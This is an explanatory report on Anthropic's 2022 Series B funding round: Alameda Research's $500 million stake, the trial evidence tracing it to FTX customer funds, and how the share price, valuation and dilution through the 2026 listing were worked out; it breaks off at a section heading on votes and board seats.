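# Anthropic's 2022 Series B funding round and Alameda Research's share of it

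## What Anthropic announced in April 2022

On 29 April 2022 Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced that it had raised $580 million in a Series B, usually a company's second main sale of shares to outside investors. Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. About $500 million came through Alameda Research, a trading firm he had co-founded. FTX and Alameda both went bankrupt that November, and court-supervised managers took over their Anthropic shares. In April Anthropic did not publish the price of the Series B shares or the fraction of the company they represented, so those figures have to be worked out from court filings and the prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing.

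### Anthropic, FTX and Alameda

Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, are siblings who had both been vice presidents at OpenAI, which developed the language model GPT-3. AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, including Tom Brown, the lead engineer on GPT-3, and Jack Clark, the policy director. The *Financial Times*, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, attributed the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

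Other sources put the founding as early as 2020 or as late as May 2021, when Anthropic announced its first large financing. The company's own date fits the evidence better. According to AI Business, most of the group left OpenAI between December 2020 and January 2021, and Anthropic registered in California on 3 February.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. It can make profits and pay them out like any other company, but it must commit to a public purpose and give its stockholders an unaudited report on that purpose every other year. In April 2022 it had about 40 staff and sold nothing to the public. It released its chatbot, Claude, the following year.

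FTX, which Bankman-Fried launched in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money and traded digital currencies. By early 2022, according to The Information, investors valued the international exchange at $32 billion and its American sister company, FTX.US, at $8 billion, based on funding rounds that winter.

Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay founded Alameda in late 2017, before FTX existed, to trade cryptocurrencies for its own profit. When FTX opened, Alameda became its main market maker, the firm that stands ready to buy when customers want to sell and to sell when they want to buy. The two were formally separate businesses with separate chief executives, but Bankman-Fried ran FTX and still owned about 90% of Alameda in August 2021. Money from "FTX's chief executive" could therefore have legally belonged to him, to FTX or to Alameda.

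### How a priced round works

In a priced round, a company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price per share. Existing shareholders normally sell nothing, but their percentage of the company falls because more shares now exist. This is called dilution.

The new shares are usually preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack. These typically include the right to get money back first if someone buys the company or it shuts down, and holders can usually convert their preferred shares into common shares. The issue price is the price at which the company first sells a class of shares. One buyer, the lead investor, usually negotiates the terms and invests the most, and the others join on those terms. Because this is only a custom, an investor that "led" a round according to a press release probably paid the most, but may not have.

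Take an invented company whose founders and staff hold 8 million shares. Investors agree to pay $5 for each new one. At that price the existing shares are worth 8 million × $5 = $40 million, and this is the pre-money valuation, the value put on the company before the new cash arrives. The company then sells 2 million new shares for $10 million. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation:

$40 million + $10 million = $50 million

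The new investors own 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20%, which equals their $10 million investment divided by the $50 million post-money valuation. A lead investor who put in $8 million of the $10 million would own 16%.

If the two sides had instead settled on $10 a share, the same $10 million would have bought 1 million of 9 million shares, or about 11%. Calculating an investor's stake therefore requires not only the size of the round but also either the valuation or both the share price and the total number of shares.

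### The Series A of May 2021

Anthropic had announced its first main funding round on 28 May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). It raised $124 million to carry out its research plan and build prototypes of "reliable and steerable" AI systems, and told investors to expect mostly research in the near term. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Anthropic listed the other investors as James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt "and others".

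The Series B eleven months later was 4.7 times as large as the Series A and brought the two rounds' total to $704 million. Three of the five investors named in 2021 were named again.

| Investor | Who they were | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Chief executive of FTX | Not named | Lead |
| Caroline Ellison | Co-chief executive of Alameda Research | Not named | Named |
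| Nishad Singh | Director of engineering at FTX | Not named | Named |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Lead | Named |
| James (Jim) McClave | Probably of the trading firm Jane Street | Named | Named |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Swiss nonprofit | Named | Named |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Co-founder of Facebook | Named | Not named |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | Named | Not named |

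Investors that Anthropic did not name may still have invested. The 2021 list was openly incomplete, and in 2022 Anthropic wrote that the round "included participation from" five people and organizations besides Bankman-Fried, which does not rule out others. Some deal databases list dozens of extra names, but Anthropic's announcement does not support any of them.

### The announcement of 29 April 2022

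Anthropic said it would use the money to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying and improving the safety of AI models that need a lot of computing power. This was a narrow purpose for such a large sum. Anthropic mentioned no product or revenue plan.

Most of the announcement describes research Anthropic had already done in two areas. The first was interpretability, which studies a network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its output. Anthropic reported that it had reverse-engineered the behaviour of small language models mathematically and had begun to find the source of pattern-matching behaviour in large ones. The second was steerability and robustness, which means getting a model to do what people want and to keep doing it in unfamiliar conditions. The company had developed baseline techniques for making language models "helpful and harmless", then improved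 on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want. It had also released a dataset to help other laboratories train models that better match human preferences.

Anthropic had also published an analysis of sudden changes in the performance of large language models and of their effects on society, which explains why a safety company wanted $580 million. If some abilities and hazards appear only once a model is big enough, a laboratory that experiments on small models will miss them, and big models are expensive to train. Anthropic itself wrote that the analysis showed a need to study safety "at scale". A company that follows this argument has to build the systems whose risks it wants to study, a drawback the announcement did not address.

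Dario Amodei similarly said the money would let the company explore the "predictable scaling properties" of machine learning, the regular improvement in performance as models grow, while closely examining capabilities and safety problems that emerge without warning. He also spoke of gradually assembling the pieces for "usable, integrated AI systems that benefit society", which was the closest the announcement came to a commercial ambition.

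Daniela Amodei said that, with the team in place, the company was concentrating on having "the culture and governance" to continue developing AI responsibly as it grew. Anthropic planned to hire more people that year and to build up teams and partnerships on policy and the effects of AI on society. The round came to $14.5 million per employee at the time, so most of it was clearly not for salaries.

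### The six named investors

Anthropic gave a job title for only one of its investors, listing him as "Sam Bankman-Fried, CEO of FTX". It listed Ellison and Singh by name only, although both worked for companies that Bankman-Fried controlled. At the time, Ellison ran Alameda jointly with Sam Trabucco, and she became its sole chief executive in August 2022.

McClave is harder to identify. *AI Business* described the Series A investor as "Infotech's James McClave". Sumability's *Biden-Backing Couple in AI and Crypto Donate Millions* describes McClave as an employee of Jane Street, a New York trading firm, and an early investor in Anthropic. The second identification is more likely because it comes from reporting on McClave in particular and directly connects the Jane Street employee to Anthropic. *AI Business* may have named a different James McClave. Bankman-Fried had also worked at Jane Street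 before starting Alameda.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research has changed its name twice. It began in 2019 as a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the welfare of future generations and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The nonprofit is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists Anthropic's Series A and Series B among its past investments.

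This charity also had a link to FTX. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, which summarises a report by *WSJ Pro Bankruptcy*, identifies the charity's co-founder Ruairi Donnelly as one of Alameda's first employees and later FTX's chief of staff. In 2019 FTX let early employees buy its digital token, FTT, at 5 cents shortly before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly took $562,000 of his salary as about 11.2 million tokens and had FTX send them to the charity as a grant. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020. This doesn't show that FTX money paid for the charity's Anthropic shares or that FTX had any say in the purchase. In total, four of the six named investors had past or present ties to Bankman-Fried's companies, but a reader could have seen only one of those ties in the announcement.

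### What the press reported

Coverage stayed close to the press release. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) repeated the six names the same day and again gave a title only for Bankman-Fried. It gave more space to the cost of computing, and for comparison described a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors that Microsoft had provided for OpenAI. TechCrunch also covered the round on 29 April, in an article by Devin Coldewey. The EA Forum's *Anthropic* cites its headline as "Anthropic's quest for better, more explainable AI attracts $580M".

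Private Equity Wire described the deal as led by FTX's chief executive, as did the newsletter Sourcery in its list of deals for 2–6 May. In June, Air Street Press's *State of AI* (2022) described Bankman-Fried's fellow investors as coming from the effective altruism community, a detail the announcement had left out.

The trade site Verdict, using figures from the data company GlobalData, ranked the round as the largest American venture deal in AI that April. The second-largest deal, a $175 million financing of the software company Harness, was less than a third of the size. American AI companies raised $2.86 billion that month, 10.4% more than in March, but the number of deals fell by a third. Without Anthropic's round, the total would have been $2.28 billion, about 12% below March.

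SiliconANGLE, Private Equity Wire, Sourcery, Air Street Press and Verdict did not give a valuation for Anthropic. Sourcery did give one for the grocery delivery company Zepto (about $900 million) in the same list, and Air Street Press gave one for the AI company Hugging Face ($2 billion). This suggests that Anthropic's valuation was not widely known, though another outlet may have had it.

In early 2023 The Information reported that the venture firm Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment in Anthropic at a pre-money valuation of $4.1 billion. Any source that gives a valuation of around $4 billion for the Series B has probably taken it from this later round.

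### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic gave no share price and no pre-money or post-money valuation. It did not say how much of the $580 million each investor contributed or what percentage of the company anyone owned. It also did not say what class of shares the investors bought, whether those shares carried votes, or whether anyone gained a board seat.

Little of this is suspicious in itself. Private American companies have no general duty to publish their valuations or lists of shareholders, and most of the sixty-odd deals in Sourcery's list that week were listed without a valuation. Anthropic had disclosed just as little about its Series A.

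The announcement does not mention Alameda Research, although most of the money came through it. SiliconANGLE, Private Equity Wire, Sourcery, Air Street Press and Verdict did not mention it either. Someone who followed the crypto industry might have recognised Ellison as Alameda's co-chief executive and wondered whether the firm was involved. Other readers had reason to think that Bankman-Fried was investing personally, or perhaps for FTX.

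## Who supplied the $580 million, and when

Sam Bankman-Fried's companies and colleagues supplied nearly all of the Series B. Alameda invested $500 million, and Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh together invested about $50 million, leaving about $30 million from everyone else. Alameda signed its investment contract in October 2021, almost seven months before Anthropic announced the round.

### The split by payer

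The Alameda figure is the best supported. At Bankman-Fried's criminal trial in October 2023, Peter Easton, an accounting professor called by the prosecution, described a Slack message in which Bankman-Fried wrote about wiring $500 million to Anthropic. Easton told the jury that the payment matched that amount. FTX customers Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte attached the transcript to their *Limited Objection* (2024), a filing in the FTX bankruptcy.

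The evidence for the $50 million figure is weaker. It comes from a *Business Insider* report summarised in *US Marshals sold the Anthropic stake forfeited by Caroline Ellison* (Drecksler, 2026), which gives only the pair's combined investment. Subtracting both amounts from the total leaves the other investors' share.

| Payer | Amount | Calculation | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda | $500 million | 500 ÷ 580 | 86.2% |
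| Ellison and Singh | About $50 million | 50 ÷ 580 | 8.6% |
| Jaan Tallinn, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and any unnamed investors | About $30 million | 580 − 500 − 50 = 30; 30 ÷ 580 | 5.2% |

The FTX-linked investors therefore supplied $550 million of the $580 million, or 94.8%. The remaining $30 million was calculated by subtraction, so any error in the other figures changes it. If Ellison and Singh invested $45 million, the other investors put in $35 million and the FTX-linked share falls to 94.0%; if they invested $55 million, the share rises to 95.7%. Either way, without the FTX-linked money the Series B would have been much smaller than the $124 million Series A.

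These are percentages of the money raised, not of Anthropic.

The source of Ellison and Singh's $50 million is less clear. Both surrendered their shares to the government under plea deals, which is consistent with the money coming from Alameda or FTX but doesn't prove it, since defendants can agree to give up property without anyone tracing what paid for it. Easton's testimony on Anthropic covered only Alameda's $500 million. He did show that customer money reached other executives' personal accounts. He found that at most $200,000 of the $5.5 million paid to Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, could have come from anyone except customers.

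### Bankman-Fried, Alameda or FTX

Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor, and he gave the payment instruction, but he did not own the shares himself. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract under which the FTX estate began selling the shares, identifies the seller, and so the legal holder, as Clifton Bay Investments LLC, "formerly known as Alameda Research Ventures LLC". According to Easton, Bankman-Fried's Slack message specified that the $500 million should come from an Alameda Research Ventures bank account. If the staff followed that instruction, the same company paid for the shares and later sold them under a new name.

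Bankman-Fried didn't always invest through Alameda. In March 2022 he bought a $100 million stake in a company called Dave through Paper Bird, which Easton described as entirely owned by Bankman-Fried. "Bankman-Fried's stake" would describe that purchase fairly exactly, but it fits the Anthropic investment only in the looser sense that he controlled Alameda.

Much of the press called FTX, the exchange, the investor, although it was not the legal holder. Forkast's *DOJ seeks to block Bankman-Fried from bringing up Anthropic fundraise in court* referred to FTX's $500 million stake. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* described Bankman-Fried as investing "through Alameda and FTX". Anthropic probably encouraged this by describing him as FTX's chief executive in its announcement. The bankruptcy made it more common, because the court handled Clifton Bay, Alameda and the exchange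 together in a case named after FTX Trading. It is reasonable to say that the FTX estate owned the shares after November 2022, but Alameda is the better name for the original buyer.

In February 2024, Kavuri and other customers disputed even Clifton Bay's ownership of the shares. They argued that customers' deposits had paid for the shares, so Clifton Bay held legal title but not the right to benefit from them. Under American bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company cannot use property it holds this way to pay its creditors in general. The customers asked the judge to refuse the sale, or at least to keep the proceeds in a separate account. On 29 February, the court approved procedures for selling the shares.

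### October 2021 or April 2022

News reports give different dates for the investment. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* put it in 2021, but the same site's *Could FTX’s Anthropic investment recoup lost billions?* put it in April 2022. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) dated it to October 2021.

The list of contracts at the end of Clifton Bay Investments' agreement explains most of the disagreement:

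- **5 October 2021:** an "M-SAFE" and an M-SAFE purchase agreement
- **4 March 2022:** a first amendment to the purchase agreement
- **27 April 2022:** a second amendment, two days before Anthropic announced the Series B

A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a common way to invest in a young company without first agreeing on its value. The investor normally pays at the start and receives no shares until the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The SAFE then converts into shares at that price or at a lower one agreed in advance. The sale agreement does not define the "M", so Alameda's contract may have differed from the standard form.

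The shares that Clifton Bay sold in 2024 were Series B preferred shares, so Alameda most likely committed to the investment in October 2021, changed the terms twice with Anthropic, and received its shares when the round closed around the end of April 2022. The list includes no separate 2022 contract for Alameda to buy Series B shares, which also suggests that Alameda got them by converting the M-SAFE. This is only modest evidence, because the agreement allows for relevant documents that are not on the list.

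Both dates are therefore defensible. Alameda signed in October 2021, and Anthropic announced the round in April 2022, which is probably also when Alameda became a shareholder. Huxiu combines the two, reporting that Bankman-Fried led the Series B in 2021, before Anthropic had announced one.

The date of the payment is harder to establish. Under an ordinary SAFE, Alameda would have paid in or soon after October 2021, but the two amendments could have changed the amount, the timing or the conversion terms. Easton told the jury that a $300 million payment to K5, an investment firm, was made on 14 April 2022, but gave no date for the payment to Anthropic.

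His testimony suggests that the money went in one payment. The Slack message was about the full $500 million, and he described a single transfer of $500 million into an Alameda account followed by "a payment" to Anthropic. By contrast, he told the jury that Alameda had funded a company called Modulo Capital in several transfers, and he discussed them separately. Instalments remain possible, though, because a chart made for a jury might have combined smaller payments.

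If Alameda paid at signing, Anthropic had already held most of the $580 million for more than six months when it announced the round in 2022.

### How Bankman-Fried came to invest

*The New York Times* published an interview with Bankman-Fried on 16 November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Grigera Naón (2026) summarised it in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. Mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. The company attracted Bankman-Fried partly because he and Amodei moved in the same technology circles and both worried about the risks of powerful AI.

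Effective altruism probably explains some of those shared circles. Huxiu describes Amodei as a follower of the movement, and describes Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in the Series A, as well-known investors within it. Bankman-Fried had said publicly that he went into crypto trading to make money and give it away, so an AI company that presented itself as a safety laboratory was an obvious candidate for his money.

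The purchase was still an investment rather than a donation. Alameda received shares, and in 2023 Bankman-Fried's own lawyers wanted to present the investment as evidence of good financial judgment. It was also one of many large investments. Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment* reported that Ellison had warned of serious financial danger to Alameda, and that Bankman-Fried was said to have gone ahead with $3 billion of venture investments anyway. Alameda put more into Genesis Digital Assets, a cryptocurrency miner, than into Anthropic. Easton traced payments to Genesis of $100 million and $550.9 million. Concern about AI may explain why Bankman-Fried chose Anthropic, but he also invested on this scale in areas unrelated to AI safety.

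Amodei's statement in the 2022 announcement doesn't discuss Bankman-Fried's reasons for investing or Anthropic's reasons for accepting.

### Whether customers' money paid for the shares

In a letter to the judge on 8 October 2023, early in the trial, prosecutors said Alameda had bought the shares with money stolen from FTX customers. Amazon had announced the previous month that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and the defence wanted to tell the jury how much the shares might now be worth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported in *Prosecutors don’t want Bankman-Fried’s lawyers mentioning his $500 million investment* that the government called this "immaterial". According to Blockworks, prosecutors argued that expecting to repay stolen money from investment profits is no defence.

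The defence replied that the rise in Anthropic's value showed that Alameda's investment strategy worked and helped rebut the government's portrayal of its venture investing. This argument concerned Bankman-Fried's judgment and did not answer the prosecutors' account of where the $500 million came from.

According to Forkast, Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and former chief technology officer, testified that Alameda had a special line of credit of up to $65 billion on the exchange, which let it spend $8 billion of customer funds. He was describing Alameda's general access to customer money, not the Anthropic purchase in particular.

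Easton supplied the specific link on 18 October. He had worked with a team from the consulting firm Brattle Group, and the news site DL News reported that prosecutors showed the jury dozens of his flowcharts. He started with each payment and followed the money backwards through the bank accounts. Once money from several sources mixes in an account, nobody can tell which dollars later left it, but it is often possible to calculate a minimum. Before Alameda paid $300 million to K5, for example, $765 million of customer money and $127 million of other money had entered the accounts he traced. Even if all the other money went to K5, customers must have supplied the rest:

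$300 million − $127 million = $173 million

Easton described a simpler path for the Anthropic investment. Customer funds moved through a series of Alameda accounts that received customer deposits, then $500 million went to an Alameda account that did not hold them, and from there to Anthropic. He mentioned no other source of money, which implies that customers supplied the full amount. He was more explicit about Modulo Capital, telling the jury that customer funds had paid for "all of the purchase".

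DL News quoted Easton saying that the money for a group of investments including Anthropic "must have come from customer funds". In the transcript, he uses those words about Genesis, Dave and K5, for which he had to rule out other inflows. In his evidence on Anthropic, he only described the transfers.

Unchained's *SBF Trial Day 11* reported that David Lisner, one of Bankman-Fried's lawyers, challenged how Easton had treated an internal FTX account that recorded customer deposits. Easton acknowledged that he had combined amounts owed to customers through FTX's bank accounts with other amounts. This could affect his $8.8 billion estimate of the total shortfall, but it has much less bearing on whether $500 million moved from accounts full of customer deposits to Anthropic.

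Lisner had objected that morning that part of Easton's evidence on another investment was speculation, but he didn't object to the Anthropic evidence. A little later, during a private discussion with the judge about political donations, his colleague Mark Cohen said the defence had "no objection to the tracing analysis". Cohen was discussing what the jury could hear, so this wasn't an admission that the analysis was right.

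Kavuri and colleagues state that Bankman-Fried admitted in his testimony on 31 October that customers' deposits had paid for the Anthropic investment. They were trying to recover the shares for customers, so they had reason to describe his words as strongly as possible. They cited that day's transcript but attached only the transcript containing Easton's evidence. They also quoted the FTX estate's statement that its business ventures were "all paid for using comingled and misappropriated funds". The managers who made that statement had taken over after Bankman-Fried left and had access to the companies' accounts.

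The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. The charges concerned FTX and Alameda as a whole, so the jury did not have to decide where the money for each investment came from. The finding about Anthropic therefore rests on Easton's tracing and the estate's statement. The tracing is good evidence, and the defence did not suggest another source for the $500 million in its reported arguments.

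Bankman-Fried still maintained his innocence when Li (2026) interviewed him for *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*. This is compatible with the admission the customers attributed to him, since a person can accept that deposits paid for the shares and still deny intending to defraud anyone.

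## Working out the share price, the valuation and the size of the stake

Alameda paid $500 million for 44,539,240 Series B shares, or about $11.23 each. The shares were about 13.5% of Anthropic, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion after the round. Anthropic kept issuing shares to others, so the same block was 7.84% of the company in January 2024 and about 3.4% after the stock market listing of November 2026.

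### The price and the number of shares

Anthropic did not announce the share price but had to state it in its certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out a Delaware company's classes of shares. Two companies that track private share prices give the same figure. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which draws on corporate filings, lists an issue price of $11.2261 and a closing date of 28 April 2022, the day before the announcement. Forge's *Anthropic stock* rounds the price to $11.23.

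The number of shares comes from the bankruptcy. Huxiu gives it as 44,539,240, citing court documents. This agrees with the rounded totals for the estate's two sales in 2024: 29.5 million shares according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, and 15 million according to Cryptonewz's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. Multiplying the number by the price gives:

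44,539,240 × $11.2261 = $500,001,962

The result is within $2,000 of $500 million, and rounding the price to four decimal places is enough to explain the difference. The price comes from corporate filings, the share count from the bankruptcy and the payment from the criminal trial, so they would be very unlikely to agree this closely if any of them were wrong.

The match also means that the estate sold as many shares as Alameda had bought, so any fall in the block's percentage before those sales came from dilution, not from Alameda selling shares.

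Alameda apparently paid the full issue price, although a SAFE can convert at a discount. The October 2021 contract may have set that price, or the parties may have agreed on it nearer the closing.

Notice.co also lists a figure of $17.18 a share in September 2021, which a user supplied. It is labelled as a 409A valuation, an appraisal of common shares for tax purposes. Appraisers usually value common shares below preferred ones, but this figure is 53% above what Alameda agreed to pay for preferred shares around that time, so the price or the date is probably wrong.

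### The valuation in April 2022

Grigera Naón, citing *The New York Times*, puts Alameda's original stake at 13.5%, and Huxiu puts it at 13.56%. Neither cites a company or court document for the percentage. They also don't specify whether it is fully diluted, meaning that it counts staff options and other rights to shares as if they were already shares. Using the more precise figure:

- **Post-money valuation:** $500 million ÷ 0.1356 = $3.69 billion
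- **Pre-money valuation:** $3.69 billion − $580 million = $3.11 billion
- **Total shares:** 44,539,240 ÷ 0.1356 = 328 million

Using 13.5% instead gives a post-money valuation of $3.70 billion, a pre-money valuation of $3.12 billion and a total of 330 million shares, so the choice makes little difference. The full $580 million round would have bought 15.7% of the company. If Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh paid the same price as Alameda, the FTX-linked investors together held 14.9%.

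Forge estimates that the Series A valued Anthropic at $623 million after the investment, or $2.57 a share. The Series B pre-money valuation was five times as high, but the share price was only 4.4 times as high. The number of shares must therefore have grown, from about 243 million after the Series A to about 277 million before the Series B shares were added. Shares and options for new staff probably account for much of the increase.

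### Where the $4 billion figure came from

Some databases give a valuation of about $4 billion for the Series B. At that valuation, Alameda's $500 million would have bought 12.5% of Anthropic, a percentage point less than the reported stake. The $4 billion figure fits early 2023 much better than April 2022.

Both Notice.co and Forge list 87,430,352 Series B shares. At the issue price, those shares would have cost $981.5 million, which is $401.5 million more than Anthropic announced. The same calculation for the Series A gives $124.6 million, in line with the announced $124 million. Anthropic therefore probably sold more Series B shares after April 2022, and the two data companies' figure of $981.5 million would include those sales as well as the round announced that month.

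Google was probably the main buyer of the 35.8 million extra shares. Forge dates the Series B to 3 February 2023 and lists Google's venture arm alongside the six investors Anthropic had named. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had invested $300 million in late 2022 for an estimated 10% of the company. At the Series B price, $300 million would have bought only about 7.5%. All the extra shares together would have come to 9.8%, so Google may have invested closer to $400 million. Alternatively, the 10% estimate may have been too high and someone else bought the rest.

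Adding the later money to the April 2022 valuation gives:

$3.69 billion + $0.40 billion = $4.09 billion

This matches the pre-money valuation that Clark reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* for Spark Capital's investment in early 2023. Forge's own estimate for the enlarged Series B is slightly lower, at $4.02 billion.

Spark's round became the Series C, which Anthropic also sold at $11.2261 a share. It raised about $446 million and took the post-money valuation to roughly $4.5 billion. The valuation rose by more than $800 million in about a year because Anthropic had sold more shares. The share price had not changed, so Alameda's shares were still worth $500 million on paper.

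The match with Clark's figure also suggests that the 13.56% is fully diluted, because investors normally calculate a pre-money valuation from the fully diluted number of shares. Working backwards from $4.1 billion, and allowing for rounding, gives Alameda an original stake of 13.3% to 13.7%, assuming that Anthropic created few other shares or options between April 2022 and early 2023. This evidence is indirect, but I would expect a worse match if the 13.56% had left out a large pool of staff options.

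Some databases have mixed up the rounds. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic · Series B* dates the round to April 2022 but names Spark as the lead investor and gives a valuation of $4.1 billion. The $704 million it lists as the amount raised is the Series A and Series B combined. Longterm Wiki's *Series B (2022-04)* (2026) correctly names Bankman-Fried as the lead, but it links to an article about a later $3.5 billion round for its $4 billion valuation. Notice.co correctly lists the $4 billion valuation under the Series C.

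Some writers may also have rounded $3.7 billion up to $4 billion. $3.7 billion is the better figure for April 2022 because it fits the share price, Alameda's reported percentage and the valuation of the next round.

### How 13.5% became 8%

When the FTX estate asked the bankruptcy court in February 2024 for permission to sell the shares, it gave its stake as 7.84%. The Block and many other outlets rounded this to 8%. According to Unchained, the percentage was calculated on a fully diluted basis as of January 2024.

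The estate still held all 44,539,240 shares, so the total number must have grown:

44,539,240 ÷ 0.0784 = 568 million

That is about 240 million more than in April 2022. Forge's list of funding rounds accounts for a little under half of the increase.

| Source of new shares | Number |
|---|---|
| Further Series B shares, probably sold mostly to Google | 35.8 million |
| Series C, May 2023 | 39.8 million |
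| First Series D shares, sold to Google in October 2023 | 35.0 million |
| Everything else, by subtraction | About 129 million |
| **Total increase** | **About 240 million** |

The last group probably consists of staff options and shares that Anthropic had promised to investors but not yet issued. Some of the promised shares were likely for Amazon, because investments like the one it made in 2023 often convert into shares later.

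The prices in later rounds support this explanation. Forge records 77.1 million shares at $20.93 in a March 2025 round where other shares cost $56.09. The lower price falls between those of May 2023 ($11.23) and October 2023 ($30), which suggests that the buyers had agreed their terms in 2023. Forge doesn't name Amazon among that round's investors, though, so the link remains uncertain.

Notice.co also shows that Anthropic had authorised 185 million Series D shares, while Forge counts only 44 million issued by the end of March 2024. The estate's count can't have included all 185 million, because together with the extra Series B shares and the Series C shares they would have added 261 million, more than the whole increase.

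Dilution cut Alameda's original percentage by 42%, but the shares became more valuable. The price rose from $11.23 to about $30, or 2.7 times. At the $18 billion valuation reported in December 2023, the stake was worth:

$18 billion × 0.0784 = $1.41 billion

The estate eventually received about $1.34 billion. Part of the difference comes from the share count. At $30 a share, an $18 billion valuation implies 600 million shares, but the estate's percentage implies 568 million. The reported valuation may have included shares that Anthropic still planned to sell.

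It is a mistake to use 7.84% to work out the 2022 valuation:

$500 million ÷ 0.0784 = $6.4 billion

Dividing what Alameda paid in 2022 by the percentage it held in 2024 overstates Anthropic's April 2022 valuation by 73%, because it counts 568 million shares when only about 328 million existed at the time.

### The 2026 stock split

Anthropic split its two main kinds of common stock, Class A and Class N, ten for one on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). Each share became ten, each worth a tenth as much, so the split didn't change anyone's percentage stake or the value of the company.

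Before the split, according to Forge, each Series B share converted into one common share, so afterwards it would have converted into ten.

| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Alameda's original shares | 44,539,240 | 445,392,400 |
| Series B issue price | $11.2261 | $1.12261 |
| Approximate price in the estate's 2024 sales | $30 | $3 |
| Series H price, May 2026 | $589.01 | $58.90 |

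Prices from before and after September 2026 are therefore not directly comparable. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its listing prospectus, gave an expected price of $70 to $78. That was 19% to 32% higher than the price investors had paid in May, which was $589.01 before adjusting for the split and $58.90 after.

The share count needs the same adjustment. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-generated article, values the original block at $43.28 billion using the first day's closing price of $97.17, which is correct for 445 million shares. Multiplying that price by the unadjusted 44.5 million shares in the bankruptcy documents would give $4.33 billion.

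### The stake as a percentage in 2026

Anthropic issued far more shares after the estate's filing than Alameda had ever owned. Forge lists 683 million pre-split shares in the Series E, F, G and H rounds. At the listing, Anthropic planned to sell another 801 million new shares, equivalent to 80 million pre-split shares.

Alameda's original block came to about 3.4% of the shares expected after the listing, which implies a total of roughly 13.1 billion. Adding Forge's later rounds and the new shares from the listing to the January 2024 total gives a similar 3.3%. This check is rough because it leaves out shares granted to staff since then and may count some of the promised shares twice.

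The percentage is lower on a fully diluted basis. Grigera Naón reported that the top of the price range would value Anthropic at roughly $1.4 trillion. Dividing this by $78 gives 17.9 billion shares, of which the block would be 2.5%. The extra 4.8 billion shares are probably mostly options and other rights to shares. Forge's figures for May 2026 support the larger count because a $965 billion valuation at $58.90 a share implies 16.4 billion shares before the listing added any.

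| Date | Original block | All shares | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, probably fully diluted | 44.5 million | 328 million | 13.56% |
| January 2024, fully diluted | 44.5 million | 568 million | 7.84% |
| November 2026, expected after the listing | 445.4 million | About 13.1 billion | 3.4% |
| November 2026, probably fully diluted | 445.4 million | About 17.9 billion | 2.5% |

The 2.5% figure is the better one to compare with the estate's 7.84%, because both include options. The 3.4% figure is the share of existing stock that the block would have represented.

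Applying the 2024 percentage to a 2026 valuation ignores this dilution. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied 7.84% by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion. It noted under the headline that the estimate came "before later dilution", but the dilution had already happened by then. At 2.5%, the shares would have been worth about $37 billion, less than a third of the headline figure.

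Multiplying the split-adjusted number of shares by the share price avoids the problem because it doesn't require a percentage. At $78 a share, the block was worth $34.7 billion.

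## What rights the shares carried, and who owned them next

Alameda's shares never gave it control of Anthropic and probably carried no votes. The FTX estate sold them in two batches in 2024 for $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. Caroline Ellison's and Nishad Singh's shares went to the US government. In October 2025, Anthropic resold what were almost certainly the same shares for about $627 million. Alameda's original block would have been worth about $43 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, in November 2026.

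### Votes and board seats

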